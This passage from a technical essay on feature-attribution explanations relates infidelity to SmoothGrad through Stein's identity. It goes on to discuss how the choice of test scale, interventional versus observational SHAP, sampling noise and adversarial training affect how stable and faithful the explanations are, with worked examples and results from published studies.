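Finding the attribution with the least infidelity is a linear regression problem. The perturbations are the inputs of the regression, the actual drops in output are the targets, and the attribution scores are the coefficients. The solution that Yeh and colleagues derive is equivalent to the usual least-squares formula:

$$\phi^*(x) = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]$$

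The matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]$ describes how far the perturbations spread in each direction. The matrix is invertible only if the perturbations cover every direction. Otherwise, several attributions have the same, lowest infidelity.

Suppose the perturbations are Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$ for every feature. The matrix is then $\tau^2$ times the identity, and the term $I f(x)$ averages to zero. Since $-I$ has the same distribution as $I$, we can call it $\epsilon$, which leaves

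$$\phi^*(x) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\,f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

A result called Stein's identity turns this into an average of slopes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\,f(x + \epsilon)\big] = \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

For a straight line with slope $a$, the left side is $a\tau^2$, the slope times the variance of the noise. Stein's identity extends this to curved functions, with the average slope in place of $a$. To prove it for one feature, we use the fact that the derivative of the Gaussian density $p(\epsilon)$ is $-\epsilon\,p(\epsilon)/\tau^2$ to replace $\epsilon\,p(\epsilon)$ in the average by $-\tau^2 p'(\epsilon)$. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from $p$ to $f$. The proof works for ReLU networks, whose outputs are continuous, but not for decision trees, whose outputs jump.

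Combining the two formulas gives $\phi^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\nabla f(x + \epsilon)$, which is exactly SmoothGrad with $\sigma = \tau$. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves a closely related result for a version of LIME that fits a linear model to the outputs at copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. That model has a free intercept, while infidelity requires the line to pass through $f(x)$, but the slopes are the same when the noise is centred on $x$. The result also holds if the noise has a different width for each feature or is correlated between features.

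Every other attribution has a higher infidelity, by an amount that depends only on its distance from SmoothGrad:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathrm{INFD}(\phi^*) + \tau^2\,\|\phi - \phi^*\|^2$$

So when $\sigma = \tau$, the raw gradient never scores better than SmoothGrad on this test, whatever the input. This guarantee is stronger than the theorem of Yeh and colleagues about averaging, although theirs also covers other kinds of smoothing and perturbation. It also suggests why smoothing made the explanation of $\max(0, x)$ worse at $x = 0.3$ in the earlier example, where the smoothing reached as far as 0.5 but the test perturbations reached only 0.1.

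For the function $x^3$, the verdict on SmoothGrad reverses with the test. SmoothGrad adds $3\sigma^2$ to every score, and under gradient matching this term is purely error. Under infidelity with $\tau = \sigma$, the same term makes the explanation optimal, and omitting it raises infidelity by $9\tau^6$.

The width of the neighbourhood matters more here than the choice between slopes and outputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that SmoothGrad also minimises the average squared distance to the slopes at copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, and that the raw gradient is the limit as the noise width goes to zero. Gradient matching over a neighbourhood of width $\tau$ therefore has the same optimum as infidelity at scale $\tau$, and it ranks all other attributions in the same order because both measures increase with distance from that optimum.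 Ye and Farnia's measure favours the raw gradient because it uses the slope at a single point, which is a neighbourhood of width zero.

### Both verdicts in one example

The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$ rises overall, with a small wave on top. Its slope is $1 + 2\cos(20x)$, which is 3 at $x = 0$ and −1 at $x = 0.157$. SmoothGrad keeps the 1 and multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-200\sigma^2}$. The table gives SmoothGrad's scores at these two inputs, along with its max-sensitivity (for a radius of 0.157) and excess infidelity at $x = 0$. Excess infidelity is infidelity minus the lowest possible value for that test scale.

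| Smoothing width $\sigma$ | Score at 0 | Score at 0.157 | Max-sensitivity | Excess, $\tau = 0.01$ | Excess, $\tau = 0.1$ | Excess, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 3.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 0.0000002 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2.96 | −0.96 | 3.92 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 0 |

For perturbations of size 0.1, smoothing with a width of 0.1 reduces max-sensitivity from 4 to 0.54. It also removes the excess infidelity, lowering the total from 0.034 to 0.004. For perturbations of size 0.01, however, the raw gradient is almost perfect, while the smoothed score is off by a factor of more than two.

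At $\tau = 0.1$, increasing the smoothing width $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 removes the remaining sensitivity but raises the excess infidelity from zero to 0.0007. In this example, smoothing lowers both sensitivity and infidelity until $\sigma = \tau$. Beyond that, more smoothing makes the explanation more stable but less faithful.

Not every model behaves like this. For $e^x$, smoothing up to $\sigma = \tau$ lowers infidelity but makes the explanations less stable. In a model with waves of several wavelengths, infidelity may rise over some range of $\sigma$ before it reaches its minimum at $\sigma = \tau$.

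However, large test scales tend to favour stable explanations. One reason is a bound in *Towards the Unification*, which limits SmoothGrad's Lipschitz value to a multiple of the model's largest gradient divided by $\sigma$. The most faithful explanation sets $\sigma$ equal to the test scale $\tau$, so its stability guarantee gets stronger as $\tau$ grows.

An appendix theorem by Yeh and colleagues shows that unstable explanations must also fail the faithfulness test at large scales. Let $A$ be the largest average change in the predicted drop when moving from $x$ to a neighbour. Let $B$ be how much the model's outputs can change under the same move, summed over the unperturbed and perturbed points. If $A > B$, the infidelity is at least $(A - B)^2/4$ at some input in the neighbourhood.

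In the sine example, the raw scores at 0 and 0.157 differ by 4, so their predictions differ by four times the size of the perturbation. At $\tau = 1$, $A$ is about 3.2 and $B$ about 0.36, so the raw gradient has an infidelity of at least 2 somewhere nearby. At $\tau = 0.01$, $A$ is 0.03, which is less than $B$, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer a more stable explanation.

### How much of the 2019 result this explains

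The derivation only partly explains why Yeh and colleagues found an improvement when they smoothed at about the scale they tested, because their experiments did not use Gaussian perturbations centred on zero.

For local explanations, they replaced the whole image $x$ with a noisy version of a black baseline image. If the baseline is zero and its noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the perturbation is $I = x - \epsilon$, which has mean $x$. Applying the least-squares formula and Stein's identity again gives

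$$\phi^*(x) = \big(xx^{\top} + s^2\,\mathrm{Id}\big)^{-1}\big(D\,x + s^2 g_0\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, $D$ is the average drop in output from the image to the noisy baseline, and $g_0$ is the SmoothGrad explanation of the black image. The slopes around $x$ don't appear in this formula at all. It therefore gives no direct reason why averaging those slopes should reduce infidelity, although that is what happened.

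To test global explanations, the researchers set random squares of the image to black. They argue that removing scattered single pixels means little because the surrounding pixels still contain most of the information. The squares were up to 10 pixels wide for MNIST digits and 10 to 30 pixels wide for ImageNet photographs. A white pixel inside a square loses all its brightness, whereas the smoothing changed each pixel by at most 0.2.

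The smoothing gave every point within the radius equal weight, so it was not Gaussian. For a model with one feature, averaging slopes with equal weights over a distance $h$ on either side of the input is optimal if every test perturbation is exactly $+h$ or $-h$. If the perturbations are spread evenly between $-h$ and $h$, the best average gives more weight to slopes near the input. Gaussian noise is special in that the best weights have the same distribution as the perturbations.

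Yeh and colleagues also rescaled each explanation by the best constant before computing its infidelity. With a single feature, this would make every nonzero score equally good and erase the differences in the sine example. With many features, the rescaled infidelity depends only on the relative sizes of the scores. Smoothing can still help in that case, for instance by changing the scores from $(3, 10)$ to $(3, 0)$ in the earlier ripple example.

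The broader point about scale carries over, because their perturbations were large and the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of large changes. As the smoothing widens, their MNIST results follow the same pattern as the sine example, which suggests but doesn't prove a similar mechanism.

### Who should choose the scale?

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be best at every scale unless the model is as simple as the explanation. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear approximation to the whole model. They conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is "futile".

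Every linear explanation of a nonlinear model is badly wrong at some input, and the proof works by choosing a second neighbourhood that contains that input. But the input may be far from anything a user cares about, so the theorem does not show that an explanation fails on the changes that matter in practice.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from country data and explained 100 of its predictions. They then changed the features that each method had scored lowest, since changing unimportant features should hardly affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best. The results were similar on credit data. The test's designer can therefore determine which method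 does best, perhaps unintentionally.

Testing at a small scale is useful because it shows what the model does near the input. In the sine example, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, but the smoothed score of 1.27 predicts a rise of 0.013. Someone trying to attack or defend the model needs to know about the larger rise. The raw gradient is also reliable at small enough scales if the model is smooth. Yeh and colleagues show that its infidelity is at most $L^2/2$ times the average fourth power of the perturbation's length, where $L$ is a limit on the curvature. Halving the length of the perturbations reduces this bound by a factor of 16.

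The argument for testing at a larger scale is that people rarely care about tiny changes. A loan applicant may wonder what would happen if they paid off \$2,000 of debt, and a slope that holds only for the first few cents would not help them. Tadesse and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations that capture broad trends may suit "what if" questions better than those that capture local variation.

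Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a theoretical version of this argument. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it are less able, as a group, to fit random labels than the original set of models. The gradient at a point is not informative for the class of all differentiable functions that stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of some linear function, which includes lines with tiny, steep wiggles. This is because any function in the class can be bent in a tiny region around the input to match the required gradient, without changing its values at the other data points.

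SmoothGrad does better on the same class of functions. Stein's identity implies that SmoothGrad's scores differ from the slopes of the underlying linear function by at most about $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, however steep the wiggles are. In the sine example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so with $\sigma = 1$ the score must be within 0.08 of the overall slope of 1.

The raw gradient still correctly gives the slope at this input, but Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation reveals about the model at other inputs. They show that gradients become informative if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be small, or if the developer attests that the explanation holds throughout a stated region.

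Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that developers often don't state the region a local linear explanation is meant to cover. They also argue that faithfulness depends on where people use the system. An explanation of an animal classifier might reasonably ignore marsupials if the classifier is used in North America, but not if it is used in Australia.

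This suggests that the people who will use an explanation should choose $\tau$, or at least know what it is. A lender free to choose it could pick a large value to hide an embarrassing sensitivity. Reporting scores at two scales would make this harder. In the sine example, a reader who saw scores of 2.96 at $\tau = 0.01$ and 1.27 at $\tau = 0.1$ could tell that the model reacts strongly to small changes but that the effect soon fades. The scale can also differ between features, since a change of 1 means something different for income in dollars than for years in a job.

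### Perturbations that leave the data

Large perturbations can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. A photograph with heavy random noise on every pixel resembles no real photograph. If an evaluator changes an applicant's age and years in work independently, some of the resulting applicants will have worked for more years than they have been alive. Training does little to constrain the model's output for such inputs, so an explanation that predicts that output well may describe behaviour that never occurs in use.

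The obvious remedy, changing features only in combinations that occur in the data, makes it harder to tell which feature the model uses. Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x_1$, and compare the correct attribution $(1, 0)$ with the wrong one, $(0, 1)$. If the perturbations of the two features are independent and of size $\tau$, the wrong attribution has an infidelity of $2\tau^2$. With a correlation of 0.99, its infidelity is only $0.02\tau^2$. With perfect correlation, the two attributions score equally well.

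SHAP faces the same choice when it fills in the features that are not yet known. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the two main options. Interventional SHAP draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones, which can create impossible combinations. Observational SHAP draws them from cases that match the known features:

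$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of known features, $\bar S$ the set of missing ones, and $v(S)$ the value that SHAP assigns to knowing $S$. Observational SHAP evaluates the model only on inputs that are realistic under the data distribution, but it can give credit to features that the model never uses. For the earlier model $f(x) = x_1$, with two standard normal features that have a correlation of 0.9, interventional SHAP gives the input $(1, 1)$ the attributions $(1, 0)$. Observational SHAP gives $(0.55, 0.45)$, because knowing $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$.

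Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, without giving it their body mass index. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They point out that this could help reveal a model that relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers deliberately left out. But the attribution is misleading as a description of what the model computes.

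Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", whereas other researchers had argued for one or the other in general. Their example of the first case is a bank that rejects a loan application. They trained a logistic regression on loan records, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with those that SHAP scored as raising the predicted risk of default most. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used interventional scores than when they used observational ones. This was almost inevitable, since in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the log odds change when that feature is set to its average. The result still confirms that observational scores can lead applicants to change features that make no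 difference to the decision.

Their example of being true to the data is the search for genes that affect a drug response. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients but simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Observational SHAP found more of the 40 genes because it shared the credit within each group. This helps a biologist decide which genes to test next, even though the scores describe the fitted model less accurately.

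Chen and colleagues think it is better for most explanations to be true to the model, which is also closer to what faithfulness means. Interventional SHAP is the usual version in practice, though Günther and colleagues say this is because it is much easier to estimate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. Neither option removes the difficulty of testing faithfulness at a large scale. Changing features independently can separate the features a model uses from those that are merely correlated with them, but partly by testing the model on cases that will never arise.

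## Whether instability comes from the model or from the explanation method

A correct explanation of a fragile model can be fragile too, as in the example of the lender's decision tree. But this defends an unstable attribution only if the model causes the instability. When two SHAP runs on the same model and applicant give different top features, the difference must come from SHAP's random sampling. Removing that difference loses no information about the model.

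### Why the gradient can change when the output does not

Even an exact gradient can differ sharply between two inputs that have the same output. Take a model with one feature, and let $g$ be its slope at $x$ and $c$ its curvature, roughly constant nearby. After a step of length $h$,

$$f'(x + h) \approx g + c\,h \qquad f(x + h) \approx f(x) + g\,h + \tfrac12 c\,h^2$$

If the output has a slope of −5 and a curvature of 1,000, a step of 0.01 changes the slope to 5. The output dips by 0.0125 and then returns to its starting value, so comparing only the outputs before and after the step would not show that the gradient has changed sign. With ten times the curvature, the same reversal takes a tenth of the step and the dip is a tenth as deep, so an output can be nearly flat and still bend very sharply.

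Yeh and colleagues show that, with many features, the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the length of the step, where $L$ is a limit on the curvature. In an image, the step can be long even if no pixel changes visibly. Changing all 150,528 colour values of a standard ImageNet input by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the input a distance of 3.9. Over a step that long, moderate curvature can change the gradient a lot.

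Researchers came to understand the 2019 attacks on explanations in terms of the model's geometry. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou related the fragility they found to the model's curvature, and Dombrowski and colleagues called their paper *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. An attacker looks for a direction in which the gradient changes quickly while the output barely changes. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it rewards correct outputs and does not directly limit the gradient.

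Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out the effect for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w^{\top}x)$, where $w$ contains the weights and $H$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient is $H'(w^{\top}x)\,w$, and between two inputs it changes by at most

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|$$

Doubling the weights quadruples this limit. The corresponding limit for Integrated Gradients also grows with the distance from the input to the baseline, so a distant baseline allows more instability. Real networks have many layers, and this limit doesn't cover those that use ReLU, whose gradients can change abruptly or, in deep networks, shatter (vary almost like white noise across inputs).

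In all these cases the instability comes from the model, because the gradient is the model's true slope at each input. A user may still not care about such a sharp bend, depending on the scale of the changes they have in mind.

### Sampling noise and settings

LIME and KernelSHAP add instability of their own. Suppose the scores from each run, $\hat\phi(x)$, scatter around the values $\phi(x)$ that unlimited samples would give, with a total variance of $s^2$. For independent runs at two inputs,

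$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(y)\|^2 = \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|^2 + 2s^2$$

If both runs use the same input, only $2s^2$ is left, so an analyst can measure this noise and subtract it. For example, if the mean squared distance is 0.10 between runs at neighbouring inputs and 0.08 between repeated runs at one input, only 0.02 comes from the change in the input. Averaging the scores of ten runs cuts the noise term by a factor of ten, and using the same random masks for both inputs can cancel some of the noise.

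Sampling noise also makes explanations less faithful. With Gaussian test perturbations of size $\tau$, the noise adds $\tau^2 s^2$ to the expected infidelity. Removing it therefore improves both stability and faithfulness, and requires only more computation.

If an analyst uses the same baseline for every input, the choice of baseline can't by itself give two neighbouring inputs different explanations, but two analysts who choose different baselines can get different explanations for the same input. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen found in *SAM* (2020) that many methods depend heavily on their settings. Changing only the random seed was sometimes enough to produce a different explanation.

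An explanation method's settings can also determine how much of the model's fragility appears in the explanation. In the earlier ripple example, the slope for the second feature swings rapidly between 10 and −10. SmoothGrad keeps much of that swing with a narrow smoothing width and almost none with a wider one. The swings come from the model, but their size in the explanation depends on the width the analyst chose. So instability can't always be traced to the model or the method alone.

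### Telling the two apart

When attributions are read as slopes, the most direct check is to change each input very slightly and compare the change in output with that input's attribution. In the ripple example, raising $x_2$ by 0.0001 raises the output by 0.001 where the slope is 10 and lowers it by 0.001 where the slope is −10. Both changes match the gradients, so the model does respond in opposite ways at the two inputs. If either attribution had failed this check, the method would have been at least partly responsible for the instability. The check needs only the model's outputs, but it can't test attributions such as SHAP scores, which describe larger changes.

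A cruder approach, similar to that of Bhatt and colleagues, compares explanations only when the model predicts the same class for both inputs. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) applies this filter to four attribution methods, four image classifiers and about 70,000 images. But the model's confidence can still change a lot within one class, and, as in the lender's tree example, a model can reach the same prediction for different reasons.

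The experiment shows that the comparison itself can create apparent instability. It rotated images by 15 degrees or shifted them by 20 pixels, then compared the old and new heatmaps pixel by pixel, so a heatmap that correctly moved with the object would score badly. The finding that rotations and shifts cause more instability than changes in brightness is therefore weak evidence about either the models or the explanation methods. The figures for how many image pairs passed the filter by keeping the same class are also inconsistent. The reported average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest rates reported for the five kinds of change average only 40.8%.

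Filtering also can't detect a method that gives every image the same heatmap. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (2025) addresses this by also measuring how much the explanation changes when the predicted class does.

### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the usual measures assume a model behaves in the same way on similar inputs. They propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in something the model computes. All their measures start from the relative change in the attribution,

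$$\Delta_\phi = \left\|\frac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|$$

where the division is entry by entry. They then take the largest ratio over neighbours $x'$ with the same predicted class:

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\Delta_\phi}{\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|} \qquad \mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\Delta_\phi}{\left\|\frac{r(x) - r(x')}{r(x)}\right\|} \qquad \mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\Delta_\phi}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|}$$

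Here $r(x)$ is an internal representation, such as the values in a hidden layer, and $h(x)$ is the model's raw output before it becomes a probability. A small minimum value in each denominator prevents division by zero. A higher ratio means a less stable explanation.

| Measure | Change in explanation relative to | What a high value can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability (RIS) | the input | The explanation is fragile, whatever the cause |
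| Relative representation stability (RRS) | the internal representation | The explanation changes although the model processes both inputs similarly |
| Relative output stability (ROS) | the output | The explanation changes although the output hardly does |

The lender's tree gives both applicants the same output, so the ROS of the correct explanation is very large. If $r(x)$ records which branch the tree uses, the RRS is much lower, because the explanation changes along with the model's processing. A high ROS with a low RRS therefore suggests that the instability comes from the model.

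If both are high, the method may be at fault, but sharp curvature can produce the same result. Even the exact gradient has a very poor ROS in the ripple example. Relative stability can help narrow down the cause of an unstable explanation, but it can't prove that the explanation is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on credit, bail and income data. For each dataset, they explained a logistic regression and a small neural network, using 100 test points and 50 perturbed copies of each point. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. Some of its advantage over LIME and SHAP could be due to sampling noise, since LIME used only 1,000 samples per explanation and SHAP only 500.

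The experiment also didn't make full use of the idea. For the neural network, $r(x)$ was the first hidden layer's values before the ReLU, which are a linear function of the input. When a ReLU unit switches on, the gradient jumps, but these values barely move. A later layer would have been a better record of how the model processed the input. Dividing by $\phi(x)$ is another weakness because it gives small scores a lot of influence. A score that goes from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a change of 1,000%, while one that goes from 5 to 5.5 counts as 10%.

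### When the explanation varies more than the model

The appendix theorem by Yeh and colleagues, described in the discussion of test scales, also compares how much the explanation varies with how much the model varies. If the predicted drops in output differ more between two neighbouring inputs than the actual drops can, the predictions must be wrong for at least one of the inputs, so the infidelity there must be high.

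Sampling noise makes an explainer's predictions vary more without changing the model, so a very noisy explainer will fail this test. The exact gradient of a model with sharp bends will also fail if the perturbations are large. The theorem therefore establishes that the explanation is unfaithful at the chosen test scale, but not whether the model or the explanation method is the cause.

### Three X-ray models, two methods

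An experiment that varies both the model and the explanation method can show how much each contributes to instability. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) does this with three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. All three had an AUC above 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation of the classes. The researchers made heatmaps with LayerCAM, which weights each location in a late layer by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++, which computes one weight for each feature map.

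They compared the heatmaps from epoch 8 of training, when most of each network was still frozen, with those from epoch 19, after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. The main measure was overlap, the area highlighted in both heatmaps divided by the area highlighted in either. They also computed the correlation between the two heatmaps.

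| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The most stable network, measured by overlap, is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 to 0.404 when the method changes. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability means little unless it names the attribution method. They warn that a developer could otherwise report only the method that makes a product look stable, and they want regulatory submissions to specify which method was used.

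That recommendation seems right, but the figures also show a large effect of the model. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap with both methods. Averaged over the two methods, the networks' overlaps range from 0.45 to 0.71, whereas the two methods' averages differ by only 0.09.

The choice of similarity measure matters even more. When similarity is measured by correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both explanation methods. One possible reason why the two measures differ is that overlap favours heatmaps that highlight large areas. Two unrelated regions that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67.

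The experiment also concerns stability under further training, not under changes to the input. Fine-tuning improved the networks, so a faithful heatmap should have changed somewhat. Neither method relies on random sampling, so the disagreement between them comes from what they compute.

*Instability and Interpretability Discrepancies Between CNNs and Vision Transformers in Keratoconus Detection* describes a similar contrast between two kinds of network that diagnose a disease of the cornea. The convolutional network's explanations varied more between runs than the vision transformer's, but removing the region they highlighted reduced that network's confidence more, which suggests that they were more faithful. Because this trade-off is between two models, it doesn't show that making one model's explanations more stable would make them less faithful.

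### Are explanations of robust models stable at no cost?

If the model causes the instability, developers can try to make it more robust. Tan and Tian's theorem suggests that a robust model's explanations are stable without any loss of faithfulness. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers search for small input changes that cause mistakes and train the model on the altered inputs.

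Yeh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to help. If an attacker can move the input by up to $\epsilon$, the expected loss under attack satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss under attack}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{ordinary loss}] + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\| + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\|\nabla^2 f(x + \delta)\|$$

The last two terms measure slope and curvature, so a model with gentle slopes and little curvature has little extra loss under attack. Yeh and colleagues infer that adversarial training effectively penalises both, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this, because training could lower the left side while the curvature on the right stays high.

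The figures from their comparison of two digit classifiers still support the inference. The attributions in the table are multiplied by the input.

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity, ordinary → robust | Infidelity, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2.32 → 0.21 | 2.42 → 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.82 → 0.13 | 1.88 → 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.05 → 0.16 | 1.78 → 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.20 → 0.14 |

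Smoothing cuts the gradient's infidelity by about a fifth on the ordinary network and hardly at all on the robust one. One would expect this if adversarial training had already removed most of the sharp bends.

The fall in infidelity is harder to interpret, because infidelity depends on the size of the model's outputs. If one network's outputs were half as large as another's, the two would make the same predictions, and equally good explanations would have a quarter of the infidelity on the first network. Yeh and colleagues rescaled the explanations before computing infidelity, but this doesn't correct for differences in the size of the networks' outputs. The robust network's explanations may be more faithful, but probably by less than the difference in the table.

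### Robust predictions without stable explanations

The link between robust predictions and stable explanations looks weaker in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024). Chen, Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on robustness. For 22,350 pairs of images, they altered one image to make its heatmap resemble the other's, and measured the distance to the target heatmap before and after the attack. The distances below are in units of $10^{-7}$.

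| Weight on robustness | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share of distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 72.6% | 28.3% | 17.3 | 10.9 | 63% |
| 10 | 60.3% | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 62% |

By this measure, an explanation is more stable if it ends further from the target, so explanations became more stable as predictions became more robust. The robust networks' explanations ended further away mainly because they had started further away, and Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to this. The attacks removed about 40% of the distance in every case.

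They also trained the model with a penalty on changes in the heatmap when random noise is added to the image. This made the explanations easier to manipulate by their measure, while accuracy under attack stayed about the same. They conclude that the robustness of explanations and the robustness of predictions can change independently. The penalty could have this effect by making all heatmaps more alike, so that the attacker starts closer to the target. That wouldn't be evidence that individual explanations had become more fragile in the usual sense.

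### Keeping the top features in place

Reducing curvature may not be enough if users look only at the top few features. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an altered explanation of an image is very close to the original in overall distance but keeps only 36% of its top 50 pixels. Another altered explanation of the same image is further from the original but keeps 92% of them. A tiny change can swap the ranking of two features that score 0.50 and 0.49, but swapping features that score 0.90 and 0.10 takes a much larger one.

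Their training method, R2ET, therefore widens the gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest, as well as reducing curvature:

$$\min\; \text{classification loss} \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k < j}\big(\phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|$$

The features are numbered in order of their scores, $\phi(x)$ is the input gradient, and the developer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) proves that R2ET has the same effect as adversarial training aimed at the ranking of the features, without the computation needed to search for a new attack at every step. It reports that, in tests on seven datasets of tables, images and graphs, R2ET resisted attacks on explanations better than existing defences and kept the model's accuracy. Wider gaps were a strong indicator that the top features would stay the same.

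R2ET avoids the loss of accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training, and the gradient is still the exact slope of the new model. But the training partly creates the clear ranking of features. A model that relied about equally on two features may come to rely more on one of them, so the clearer explanation doesn't show what the original model did.

### More stable relative to inputs, less stable relative to outputs

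Bhusal and colleagues found a case in which the conclusion about adversarial training depends on how one measures stability. On each of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, they trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one that combined adversarial training with a blurring filter in an early layer. The filter is part of the model, so the third network's input gradient is still exact. They explained the networks' predictions on 1,000 images that all three classified correctly.

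To measure stability relative to the input, they added noise to an image without changing the predicted class and compared the two heatmaps with SSIM, the index of visual similarity. Adversarial training increased the similarity on all three datasets, and the filter increased it further. But the relative output stability, for which lower values are better, got worse in all six comparisons:

| Dataset and explanation | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
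|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Bhusal and colleagues see this as a failure of adversarial training, since explanations can change even when the output hardly does. But the ratio can rise without the explanations becoming less stable, because adversarial training also makes the outputs more stable. Suppose an ordinary network's explanation changes by 20% while its output changes by 0.10, which gives a ratio of 2. If a robust network's explanation changes by only 10% and its output by 0.04, the ratio is 2.5, even though the explanation is more stable. The result therefore supports a weaker conclusion,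 that adversarial training can stabilize a model's outputs more than its gradients.

The filter recovered part of the loss, but all its values in the table are still slightly worse than those of the ordinary network. Some of the differences are tiny, and the table has no margins of error.

The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how much the model's performance fell. Adversarial training improved the result in three of the six comparisons, left one unchanged and made two slightly worse. This fits Tan and Tian's claim.

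Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. Even after this training, the Imagenette network wasn't very robust, with only 12.2% accuracy under attack.

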